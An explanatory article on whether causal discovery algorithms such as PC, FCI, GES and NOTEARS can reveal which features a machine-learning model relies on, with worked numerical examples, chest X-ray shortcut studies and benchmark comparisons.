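# Can causal discovery show which features a model depends on?

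## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A machine-learning model is a function that training fits to examples. It takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a prediction, written Ŷ, of some target, written Y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Training pushes the predictions towards the right answers on the examples, but it doesn't determine how the model reaches them. A network can score well by using cues that have little to do with the disease, such as the style of lettering on the film or a tube that doctors insert only after the diagnosis. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it matters because a shortcut that works in one hospital may fail in the next.

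Several groups of researchers want to find shortcuts with causal discovery, a family of algorithms that infer a graph of causes and effects from data. Whether this can work depends on what they are trying to find, because the phrase "the features a model depends on" combines two questions. The first is whether the model relies on the feature, meaning that its output would change if someone changed the feature and left the rest of the input alone. The second is whether the feature causes the target in the world. When a model relies on a feature that predicts the target in the training data without causing it, the reliance is correlational.

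"Feature" here usually means a macro-feature, a property of the input that people can name, such as fluid in the lung or the shape of a bird's wing. The reason, according to *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020), is that a single pixel may contribute almost nothing to a prediction while a pattern across many pixels contributes a lot.

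### Four combinations

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so the two often appear in the same X-rays. The target here is the label that a radiologist writes after looking at the film. The lung's appearance causes that label, but the drain does not, since a film with a drain and a fully re-expanded lung should be labeled "no pneumothorax". These two features and two imaginary models fill all four cells.

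| | Feature causes the label | Feature does not cause the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Output responds to the feature** | Collapsed lung, in a model that works from the lung | Drain, in a model that works from the drain |
| **Output does not respond** | Collapsed lung, in a model that works from the drain | Drain, in a model that works from the lung |

Real classifiers come close to both kinds. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on a collection in which only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax. It was right on 93.3% of ordinary test images. They then used an image generator to erase the pneumothorax from test images while leaving the drain in place, so that the correct answer became "no", and accuracy fell to 17.9%. They had trained a second classifier on other data, both to classify images and to outline the pneumothorax and the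 drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%.

After the collapsed lung, the cause of the label, was erased, the first classifier still answered "yes" in about four films out of five. This puts the collapsed lung in the bottom left cell, or very near it. We can only infer that the classifier relied on the drain instead, because every edited film still had its drain. A direct test would erase the drain and keep the collapse.

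DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran a direct test on a different disease. They swapped laterality markers, which label the patient's left or right side, between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. A marker of the style more common among positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The markers don't cause COVID-19, so changing them showed that the model's reliance on them is correlational.

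The bottom right cell is the easiest to misread. If a model worked from the lung alone, its output would still be higher on films with drains, because drains go with collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). A correlation between drain and output therefore cannot distinguish the right-hand cells. Holding the disease fixed helps a little. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) compared films without a pneumothorax and found that MedCLIP, a model that links medical images to text, gave higher pneumothorax confidence to those with a drain. That suggests reliance on the drain, though patients with drains may differ in other visible ways.

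Whether an image feature can cause the target also depends on where the labels come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would if the label was read off the image, but not if the label is a biopsy result for a skin lesion, because editing the photograph doesn't change the tissue. In the biopsy case the disease causes the image, so no image feature can be a cause of Y, and the useful question is whether the feature is an effect of the disease or merely correlated with it. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen the blood tests.

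### Seeing and doing

A small numerical example shows exactly how correlation differs from reliance. Let C be a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Let S be C plus independent noise of variance 1, and let Y be C plus its own independent noise. A causal graph draws each variable as a node, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so the graph here is S ← C → Y. C is a confounder of S and Y, a common cause that makes them correlate although neither affects the other. The source of the COVID films was also a confounder, because positives and negatives came from different sources and the source determined both the label and the style of the marker.

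Suppose model A outputs 0.5C + 0.5S and model B outputs C. If N is the noise in S, A's output is C + 0.5N, which has variance 1.25 and covariance 1.5 with S. S has variance 2, so the correlation between A's output and S is 1.5/√2.5, about 0.95. For B, it is 1/√2, about 0.71. Someone who had only the outputs and the values of S would see a strong correlation for both models. But raising S by 1 while holding C fixed changes A's output by 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged.

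Raising S in this way is an intervention. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(S = s) means setting S to s from outside, which cuts the arrow from C into S. Seeing that S equals s is different, because a high S is also evidence of a high C:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of output with S | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Average output when S is seen to equal s | 0.75s | 0.5s |
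| Average output under do(S = s) | 0.5s | 0 |

B's entire 0.5s in the middle row comes through C. So does 0.25s of A's.

On the training distribution, using S raises A's mean squared error modestly, to 0.25 above B's. If S kept its variance at a new hospital but lost its link to C, that gap would grow to 0.75, while B's error would not change. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use the same idea to measure correlational reliance. They replace the core feature (here C) with an independent draw, keep the spurious one (here S), and compute the covariance between the model's new output and the original target. This covariance is 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

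With images, the hard part is changing only one thing. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single finding to X-rays that had none, and the scores for other findings also changed in the existing models they tested. In one of them, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. They interpret this as shortcut learning, and much of it probably is. But radiologists who checked the edited X-rays also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of cases for most of the other findings requested, and in 92% when the request was for fluid in the lungs, so some of the rise in the heart scores may have been correct. *RadEdit* describes the same problem when removing a finding. An earlier editing method tended to delete the chest drain along with the pneumothorax, so *RadEdit* masks off the region to keep.

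### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate them with a language model that refuses harmful requests. An association question is whether certain activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt, correlate with refusal. An intervention question is whether replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

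The correlations of 0.95 and 0.71 measure association, and the shifts of 0.5 and 0 measure the effects of intervention. An example of a counterfactual is that Model A, which returned 1.5 for a patient with C = 1 and S = 2, would have returned 0.5 if S had been 0. We can easily calculate this because we know A's formula and can rerun it with C held fixed. To answer the same kind of question about Y, we would need a model of how the world produced this patient's Y.

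By definition, a model relies on a feature if intervening to change the feature changes the model's output, so even a high correlation between the two cannot establish reliance on its own. The same is true of activations inside the network. As Joshi and colleagues point out, activations that predict refusal well may have no influence on it if something in an earlier layer causes both.

### Why importance scores do not settle it

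The usual tools for explaining a prediction give each feature a score, and the two best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear one, that approximates the original near one input, balancing closeness of fit against simplicity. For an image, it highlights patches. When Sani and colleagues applied it to a bird classifier, the patches covered the bird. They didn't show whether wing shape or wing pattern mattered, because both occupy the same pixels.

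SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change in the model's expected output when its value becomes known. To compute the expected output, SHAP commonly draws values for the unknown features either without regard to the known ones (the interventional rule) or from their distribution given the known ones (the conditional rule).

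The choice of rule determines whether S gets credit in model B. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that under the interventional rule, a feature's score in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its mean. S scores 0.5S in model A and 0 in model B, which matches what the models do. Under the conditional rule, S scores S/4 in model B, even though B gives it no weight. This score is the average of two changes in B's expected output: learning S before C moves it from 0 to S/2, and learning S after C doesn't move it. Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health-survey records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index, and the conditional scores still gave body mass index credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes such a variable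 as having "no interventional effect" and notes that some researchers want it to receive credit because it may carry indirect influence.

For linear models, the interventional rule nearly answers the question about the model. A score of zero still needs careful reading, because in model A the score for S is zero for any patient whose S is at the mean. For all other patients, dividing the score by the distance of S from the mean recovers the weight. No such correction is available in general for richer models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the gap between the output and its baseline average and which, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, score each feature from its own function alone. They proved that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of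 these scores may do no better than random guessing at whether the output is sensitive to a feature near a given input. This is mainly because the baseline mixes in the model's behaviour far from that input. They argue that it works better to fix the exact question and then run the model many times on changed inputs.

Neither SHAP formula includes Y. The scores depend only on the model and the distribution of the inputs, so at best they hint at what causes Y in the world. Such hints can be useful, for example to a biologist choosing which genes to test next. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores brought more of the 40 genes back into the ranking than interventional scores did, because they spread credit among correlated genes. But spreading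 credit this way also gives credit to S in model B, where S causes neither the output nor the target. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that most compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about the data that studies rarely state.

### Which data each question needs

Studying a model's reliance on features requires data that pair the features with the model's predictions, or with its activations if the question is about something inside the network. The target, Y, isn't needed. Access to the model helps a great deal because one can then change an input and run it again, but Sani and colleagues want a method that works from the predicted values alone, for cases where a company keeps its model private. Studying what causes Y requires the training data, or similar data that pair the features with Y, but not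 the model.

The features that affect the label Y may differ from those that affect the model's output Ŷ, even when the model is accurate and Ŷ nearly equals Y. In the drain example, a perfect causal graph of the films and their labels would have no arrow from drain to label, whichever of the two classifiers someone trained, so it cannot show whether a classifier relies on the drain. To call a model's reliance on a feature correlational, we need evidence both that the output responds to the feature and that the label does not.

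Researchers disagree about how to get the first kind. Sani and colleagues propose running a causal discovery algorithm on the features and the predictions, then using the resulting graph to identify which features may cause the output. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence must match the level of the claim, so a claim about what drives a model's behaviour requires intervening on the model. Another proposal, which needs less computation, is to train with a penalty term in the loss that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, in the hope that the remaining features are nearly the ones causal discovery would have picked.

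## How causal discovery algorithms infer a graph, and what they assume

A causal discovery algorithm starts from a data table. Each row is one case, such as an X-ray, and the columns are variables, namely the features and either the output Ŷ or the target Y. In the simplest setting, nobody has intervened on any variable, so the algorithm must rely on correlations and similar statistics.

Causal discovery algorithms rely on conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, among cases that share the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Two assumptions connect these independences to a graph. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes, so in the graph S ← C → Ŷ, S is independent of Ŷ given C. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data follows from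 the graph rather than from coincidence. Under both assumptions, an algorithm can use the independences it finds to infer which graphs could have produced them.

Most methods also assume acyclicity and causal sufficiency. Acyclicity means that no variable causes itself through a feedback loop. Causal sufficiency means that the table includes every common cause of the variables in it.

### The PC algorithm

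PC, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, makes all four assumptions. It is a constraint-based method, meaning it builds the graph from independence tests.

In the earlier example, C has variance 1 and S is C plus noise of variance 1. Suppose a model's output Ŷ is C plus its own independent noise of variance 1. (Ŷ needs noise because an output that is an exact function of a feature violates faithfulness.) The correlation is 0.71 between C and S and between C and Ŷ, and 0.5 between S and Ŷ.

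PC begins with an edge between every pair of variables and no directions. It tests each pair for plain independence and deletes the edge if the pair passes. Here all three correlations are well above zero, so all three edges stay. PC then tests each connected pair again, this time given one other variable. For S and Ŷ given C, the partial correlation is the plain correlation minus the product of the other two, divided by a scaling factor:

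(0.5 − 0.71 × 0.71) / √((1 − 0.71²)(1 − 0.71²)) = 0

The unrounded product is exactly 0.5. For normal variables, a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence, so PC deletes the edge between S and Ŷ and records {C} as the set that separated them. The other two partial correlations are both 0.58, so PC keeps the edges from C to S and Ŷ, leaving S – C – Ŷ.

With more variables, PC would next condition on sets of two, then three, and so on. It draws these sets only from the current neighbours of the two variables. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, explain why this is enough. If the true graph has no edge between two variables, the direct causes of one of them separate the pair, and as long as the tests are right, those causes are still among that variable's neighbours.

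PC next looks for colliders, which are variables with arrows pointing in from both sides. Suppose two independent features A and B, each of variance 1, both feed into an output Ŷ = A + B + noise of variance 1. A and B have a correlation of 0, but their partial correlation given Ŷ is −0.5, because if the output is high and A is low, B is probably high. Conditioning on a collider therefore creates dependence, whereas conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork removes it. So for each path X – M – Z with no edge between X and Z, PC draws X → M ← Z if M is not in the set that separated X from Z. For A and B the separating set was empty, so PC draws A → Ŷ ← B. In S – C – Ŷ the separating set was {C}, so C is not a collider.

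Three rules then direct whatever edges they can:

1. If X → M – Z and there is no edge between X and Z, draw M → Z. The opposite arrow would make M a collider, and PC would already have found it. For example, if a doctor's decision D depends on the output, PC extends A → Ŷ ← B with Ŷ → D.
2. If X → M → Z and there is also an undirected edge X – Z, draw X → Z, because the opposite arrow would complete a loop.
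3. If X – Z, X – K → Z and X – L → Z, and there is no edge between K and L, draw X → Z. The opposite arrow would force both K and L to point into X to avoid loops, which would create a new collider.

None of the rules applies to S – C – Ŷ, so PC returns it without any arrows.

### Equivalence classes

The missing arrows aren't a defect of PC. Three graphs without hidden variables fit the example, and all of them produce exactly the same variances and correlations:

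| Graph | Equations that produce the data |
|---|---|
| S ← C → Ŷ (fork) | C has variance 1; S = C + noise of variance 1; Ŷ = C + noise of variance 1 |
| S → C → Ŷ (chain) | S has variance 2; C = 0.5S + noise of variance 0.5; Ŷ = C + noise of variance 1 |
| Ŷ → C → S (chain) | Ŷ has variance 2; C = 0.5Ŷ + noise of variance 0.5; S = C + noise of variance 1 |

If all the noise is normally distributed, the whole distribution is the same in each row, so no amount of data can distinguish the rows. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. They have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders. PC's output represents the whole class, with an arrow only where the edge has the same direction in every member.

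Changing a model's prediction doesn't change the X-ray, so the output cannot cause the features, and we can rule out the bottom row. Both remaining graphs contain C → Ŷ, and neither has an edge from S to Ŷ. This correctly describes the model, whose output responds to C but doesn't change with S when C is held fixed.

The direction between S and C is still undetermined, and it matters if C can change in response to S. In the chain, raising S by 1 would raise C by 0.5 on average, which would raise the output too. In the fork, the output would not change. This difference matters for predicting how the model's predictions would change if S changed in the world, but not for editing an image while holding everything else in it fixed.

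### FCI and hidden common causes

PC can draw false arrows when causal sufficiency fails. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three measured variables. One hidden variable causes X₁ and X₂, and another causes X₂ and X₃. The only independence is between X₁ and X₃, the same pattern that A, B and Ŷ produced, so PC returns X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ even though neither X₁ nor X₃ affects X₂.

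Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. It starts as PC does, by deleting edges and finding colliders. But when there are hidden causes, the set that separates two variables may include variables that are not neighbours of either. FCI therefore uses its provisional graph to list more candidates for this set, runs more tests with them, and deletes more edges. These extra tests can make it very slow. FCI then erases the provisional directions, finds the colliders again and applies ten orientation rules.

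The result is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. Each end of each edge has a mark:

- An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end.
- A tail means that it does, directly or through other variables.
- A circle means that the independences are compatible with both.

These readings assume that nothing unmeasured decides which cases enter the sample. If the output cannot cause the features, every edge between a feature Z and the output has an arrowhead at Ŷ, and the mark at Z carries the information. Sani and colleagues read the possible results as follows:

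| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z causes the output |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z does not cause the output, and the two share a hidden common cause |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z causes the output, or they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| No edge | Z and the output are independent given some set of the measured variables |

In the running example, FCI returns S o–o C o→ Ŷ even with the constraint that the output causes nothing. The circle at C on the edge to Ŷ remains because C might cause S and share a hidden cause with Ŷ without causing Ŷ, which would also make S and Ŷ independent given C. PC returned C → Ŷ because it assumes that no such hidden cause exists.

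Adding variables can let the algorithm replace the circle with a tail. Suppose the table also contains two independent causes of C that affect the output only through C. If C and Ŷ merely shared a hidden cause, C would be a collider between each of those two variables and Ŷ, so conditioning on C would make each variable dependent on Ŷ. If the tests instead show that both are independent of Ŷ given C, C must be a cause of Ŷ.

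### GES and the BIC score

Score-based methods give each candidate graph a number and look for the graph with the best one. Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, commonly uses the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes complexity. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, write it as

score(G) = log L(G) − (α/2) · k · log n

Here L(G) is the highest likelihood of the data under graph G, n is the number of cases, and k is the number of parameters, usually the number of edges. The original BIC has α = 1.

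GES starts with no edges. It first adds the edge that raises the score most, and repeats this until no addition raises it further. It then deletes edges in the same way, because some early additions become unnecessary once others are in place. Many versions add a third phase that reverses edges. GES moves between equivalence classes instead of single graphs. For linear models with normal noise, BIC gives every graph in a class the same score.

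With 1,000 cases of C, S and Ŷ, the penalty for each edge is half of log 1,000, or about 3.5. An edge from C to S or Ŷ improves the log-likelihood by about 347, and an edge between S and Ŷ by only 144, so GES starts with one of C's edges. C's other edge then improves it by another 347 if C is the middle of a fork or chain, but by only 203 if C is a collider. Once both edges are in place, an edge between S and Ŷ would improve the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average, by chance alone. This is less than the penalty, so GES stops at S – C – Ŷ, the same class that PC found.

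### NOTEARS and the scale of the variables

PC and GES both change a graph one edge at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a smooth optimization problem, which standard numerical software can solve. Their method, NOTEARS, puts the effects of d variables on one another into a d × d matrix W, where the entry in row i and column j is the weight of variable i in the equation for variable j. It then minimizes the squared error of those equations plus an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights to zero, subject to

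tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

This condition holds exactly when the graph has no loops. W∘W is W with every entry squared, which stops positive and negative weights from cancelling. In its kth power, a variable's diagonal entry is above zero only if some path of k steps leads from that variable back to itself. The matrix exponential adds up all the powers, dividing the kth by k!, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal. The zeroth power contributes d, so subtracting d leaves only the contribution from loops. If two variables affect each other with weights a and b, the left side is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is about 1.09 when both weights are 1 and zero if either weight is zero.

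Zheng and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't need faithfulness. They cite proofs that, given enough data, the graph with the lowest squared error is a true one. But NOTEARS may stop at a graph that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. In their tests on ten-variable graphs, it usually came close to the best possible score.

NOTEARS also returns a single graph where PC and GES return a class, which raises the question of where the extra information comes from. It comes from the scale of the variables. Squared error adds up the variance that each equation leaves unexplained, and in the running example this sum depends on the units:

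| | Fork S ← C → Ŷ | Chain S → C → Ŷ | C last: S → C ← Ŷ and S → Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| C in units ten times smaller | 102 | 53 | 36.8 |
| Every variable rescaled to variance 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |

In the original units, the fork, which is the true graph, has the lowest squared error because all three noise terms have variance 1. Equal noise variances are one condition under which squared error identifies the true graph. If C is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, the graph with the lowest squared error has the output causing the feature. If all three variables are rescaled to have equal variance, the fork and the chain tie, so squared error can't determine the direction.

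Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the pattern of variances in simulated data had inflated NOTEARS's results. In typical simulations each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise of its own, so variance grows along the causal order. They measured the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 94% in their simulated data, but was 57% in a real dataset of protein signals, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and it performed as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

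### Finding directions from the shape of the noise

There is a sounder way to choose between members of an equivalence class if the noise isn't normally distributed. Let C and N be independent variables, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let S = C + N. Subtracting C from S leaves N, which is independent of C, as it should be if C causes S. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of C from S is S/2, and its error is 0 when S is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when S is 0. This error is uncorrelated with S, but its size depends on S, so a model in which S causes C and adds independent noise doesn't fit.

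If two variables are linearly related and jointly normal, regressing either one on the other leaves errors that are independent of the predictor, so both causal directions fit the data. With non-normal noise, the errors are independent only in the true direction. LiNGAM, a method for linear models, uses this fact to recover the whole graph, assuming there are no hidden common causes. Reisach and colleagues summarize similar proofs for additive-noise models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. If the functions are nonlinear, the direction is identifiable even when the noise is normal. We already know that a model's features determine its output, so these methods mainly help to find which features cause which.

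### Which method needs what

PC, FCI, GES and NOTEARS all assume the Markov condition and acyclicity. They differ in the rest:

| Method | Faithfulness | Causal sufficiency | Other requirements | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Yes | Yes | Suitable independence tests | The true equivalence class |
| FCI | Yes | No | Suitable independence tests | A PAG in which every tail and arrowhead is correct |
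| GES | Yes | Yes | A suitable score, such as BIC for linear models with normal noise | The true equivalence class |
| NOTEARS | No | Yes | Linear effects and a suitable scale, such as equal noise variances | The true graph, if the solver finds the lowest error |

FCI also identifies every edge mark that the independences determine. Where it leaves a circle, some graph compatible with the independences has a tail there and another has an arrowhead.

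### Errors in limited samples

With real data, PC has to test on a sample whether a correlation is zero, and one wrong result can cause other errors. In the running example, a test at the usual 5% level on a dozen cases would miss the 0.5 correlation between S and Ŷ more than half the time. PC would then delete the edge between them and record an empty separating set. If it kept the other two edges, it would label C a collider and draw S → C ← Ŷ. Both arrows would point the wrong way or, if we forbid arrows out of the output, the collider would contradict that constraint.

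Wrong deletions can also leave false edges. Colombo and Maathuis describe a case with five variables in which X₁ and X₃ together separate X₂ from X₄. If PC first deletes the edge X₃ – X₄ by mistake, X₃ is no longer a neighbour of X₄, so PC never tests the correct separating set and the false edge X₂ – X₄ remains. If PC had tested the pairs in a different order, it would have removed that edge.

They found that the order of the variables could matter a great deal in practice. They ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, listing the genes in 25 random orders. Each run found about 5,000 edges, but only about 1,500 appeared in every run. About 2,000 of the edges in a typical run appeared in half of the runs or fewer. Their remedy, PC-stable, waits until the end of each round before letting deletions affect which tests come next. This makes the set of edges the same for every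 order, but not necessarily correct. In the five-variable case, PC-stable still wrongly removes the edge X₃ – X₄.

Faithfulness is a stronger assumption when the sample is finite. Suppose a model outputs C − S plus noise of variance 1. S contains C, so C's direct weight of 1 is cancelled by its contribution through S, and the output is uncorrelated with C. PC deletes the edge between C and Ŷ in its first round, and anyone reading the graph would conclude that the model ignores C. Exact cancellation is improbable if the weights are random, but near-cancellation can cause the same error. If the model outputs C − 0.9S plus the noise, the correlation between C and the output is 0.07. With 500 cases, the sample correlation must exceed about 0.09 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would usually miss this dependence.

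Reliable results therefore need strong faithfulness, the assumption that every partial correlation is either exactly zero because of the graph or larger than some threshold. This becomes harder to satisfy as variables are added. With ten variables, there are 11,520 ways to choose a pair and a conditioning set, and PC can make an error if any combination it tests has a small partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to zero.

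GES can fail in a different way, by returning a graph with a worse BIC score than the true graph. This happened when Nazaret and Blei ran it on simulated data with 10,000 cases, so the errors came from the search rather than the score. GES had added too many edges in its first phase and then reached a graph that no single deletion would improve. Their variant, XGES, deletes an edge as soon as doing so improves the score, and its graphs were closer to the true graphs in all their simulations.

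### How accurate the methods are

*Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) notes no general ranking of constraint-based and score-based methods, but cites one extensive comparison in which GES beat PC at various sample sizes. *Embracing Discrete Search* (2025) introduced FLOP, a score-based method for linear models that searches over orderings of the variables, and reported strong accuracy on standard benchmarks.

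*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of 18 methods, not including FLOP, on 1,200 simulated systems with known graphs. Of these systems, 1,000 were synthetic, 100 imitated real operations such as a hospital's, and 100 used scientific formulas. Each method received 1,000 cases. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. The control puts the variables in random order and regresses each on those before it.

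| Method | Synthetic | Operations | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GIES, a version of GES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

PC and NOTEARS barely beat the control on F1, if at all. That measure is somewhat unfair to them, because the control finds true arrows by proposing a great many. The control averaged 218 errors on the synthetic systems, against 115 for PC and 104 for NOTEARS, where an error is an edge that must be added, deleted or reversed to reach the true graph. PC may also lose points for edges that it rightly leaves undirected, but GIES can also leave edges undirected and did much better.

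Improving the acyclicity constraint has not helped much. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) describes DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS that replaces the matrix exponential with a log-determinant. In CausalArena, DAGMA scored 0.28, 0.18 and 0.18, almost the same as NOTEARS.

On synthetic systems with 30 variables, most of the improvement from adding data came between 100 and 1,000 cases, and more data made little difference after about 2,000. NOTEARS and LiNGAM hardly improved, even with 10,000 cases. The guarantees for unlimited data apply only when a method's assumptions hold, and many of these systems had nonlinear effects, which violate both methods' assumption of linearity.

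FoundCause is one of a newer group of neural networks that learn to predict graphs from many datasets whose graphs are known. Their accuracy depends on how closely new data resemble the training data. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CauScale* that their network reached an average precision of 99.6% on data like its training data and 84.4% on other data. In CausalArena, which uses the stricter F1 measure, CauScale scored 0.41 on the synthetic systems and 0.21 on the formulas. Li and colleagues also tested methods on 13 real datasets with published graphs, which experts drew up and nobody can fully verify. FoundCause's score fell to 0.21 on these datasets, and the best method, another pretrained network called CDFM, scored 0.39.

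## The case for running causal discovery on a model's predictions

The philosopher James Woodward holds that X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change the distribution of Y. This is why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but the shadow doesn't explain the height, although anyone who knows the sun's position can calculate either from the other. Sani and colleagues apply this account to prediction algorithms. For them, explaining a model's output means finding the macro-features that would change it if someone changed them. They propose three steps:

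1. Train the model in the usual way and record its prediction Ŷ for each input.
2. Run FCI on a table of macro-features and predictions, forbidding any arrow out of Ŷ.
3. Sort the features by their edges to Ŷ into causes (→), possible causes (o→) and features that only share a hidden cause with the output (↔).

An auditor needs only the model's predictions and a set of inputs annotated with features. The results are in terms people understand, and the method allows for features missing from the annotations. Sani and colleagues say in the abstract of the version published in 2025 that existing causal methods explain predictions by small units such as pixels and assume that no hidden confounder links features to predictions.

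A prediction can have confounders even though the pixels determine it completely, because any list of macro-features is incomplete. If the network relies on an unlisted feature that also affects a listed one, the listed one will correlate with the output even if it doesn't influence it. Sani and colleagues therefore assume that the output is roughly a function of some full set of macro-features plus noise, and that the list contains only part of this set. They also assume that the Markov condition and faithfulness hold for the full set and that no listed feature is an exact function of the others.

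### A test with simulated shapes

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on artificial images. Each image may contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R), along with random pixel noise. Horizontal bars and circles make rectangles more likely. The target Y depends only on V and C, and each of these four cases makes up a quarter of the images:

| Vertical bar | Circle | Chance that Y = 1 |
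|---|---|---|
| No | No | 38% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | No | 88% |
| Yes | Yes | 98% |

They generated 5,000 images and trained ResNet18, a standard image network, which reached 81% accuracy on 2,000 test images. The best strategy is to answer 1 unless the vertical bar and the circle are both absent, which is right 81.4% of the time. A network that ignored either shape could do no better than always answering 1, which is right 75.3% of the time. So we know from the accuracy alone that the network relied on both shapes, and we can check FCI's graph against this.

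They then left the circle off the feature list, as an expert might overlook a feature that matters, and ran FCI on H, V, R and Ŷ. The simulation's equations imply two independences among these variables:

- V and R are independent given H, because V is related to R only through H.
- H and Ŷ are independent given V, because H is related to the output only through V.

A random number drawn for each image raises the chance of a horizontal bar (H) by as much as it lowers the chance of a vertical bar (V), which gives H and V a correlation of −1/3. H and Y are also negatively correlated under these equations, although the paper's text describes them as independent.

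FCI deletes the edges V – R and H – Ŷ. The remaining four form a square, with H and Ŷ at opposite corners and V and R at the other two. Next comes the collider rule. R lies between H and Ŷ but does not belong to the set that separated them, which was {V}, so both of R's edges get an arrowhead at R. Likewise, Ŷ lies between V and R but does not belong to {H}, so both of its edges get an arrowhead at Ŷ. The result is:

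V o→ Ŷ ↔ R ←o H, plus the edge H o–o V

This agrees with what Sani and colleagues report. The edge R ↔ Ŷ correctly indicates that adding or removing a rectangle wouldn't change the output, and that something missing from the list, here the circle, affects both R and Ŷ. If H and V had been independent, as the paper's text implies, the edge between them would disappear, but the marks at Ŷ would be the same.

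V is only a "possible" cause because the same independences would hold if V caused H and merely shared a hidden cause with the output. Adding the circle to the list wouldn't settle this. But if we know that vertical bars don't cause horizontal ones, we can put an arrowhead at V on the edge between V and H. Since V is not a collider, its other edge must point away from it, which gives V → Ŷ. Sani and colleagues allow for such background knowledge and warn that without it the results may be only weakly informative.

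FCI could also easily miss the edge between R and Ŷ. Sani and colleagues describe the other shapes as highly correlated with Y, but rectangles are related to the output in two ways that nearly cancel. They tend to appear with circles, which raise the output, and with horizontal bars, which go with a lower output because they tend to appear when vertical bars are absent. For the best possible classifier, the correlation between R and Ŷ is only about 0.03. A test at the 5% level on 5,000 images would detect it about 58% of the time. When the test missed it, FCI would delete the edge, and the graph would no longer show that the list lacks a cause. Sani and colleagues present one graph from this simulation, so we don't know how often new images would produce the same one.

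### Birds

For their first test on real images, Sani and colleagues used photographs from a public collection covering 200 bird species. They grouped the species into nine classes, such as sparrows, and balanced the classes, which left 3,538 images. ResNet18 classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. The collection describes each bird by 312 yes-or-no attributes, which the researchers merged into 26 broader ones, such as back pattern.

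They ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the images with replacement) and counted how often each attribute had a → or o→ edge to the output. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape had such an edge most often. Most other attributes rarely did, and the researchers suggest the network may need tuning to use more of them.

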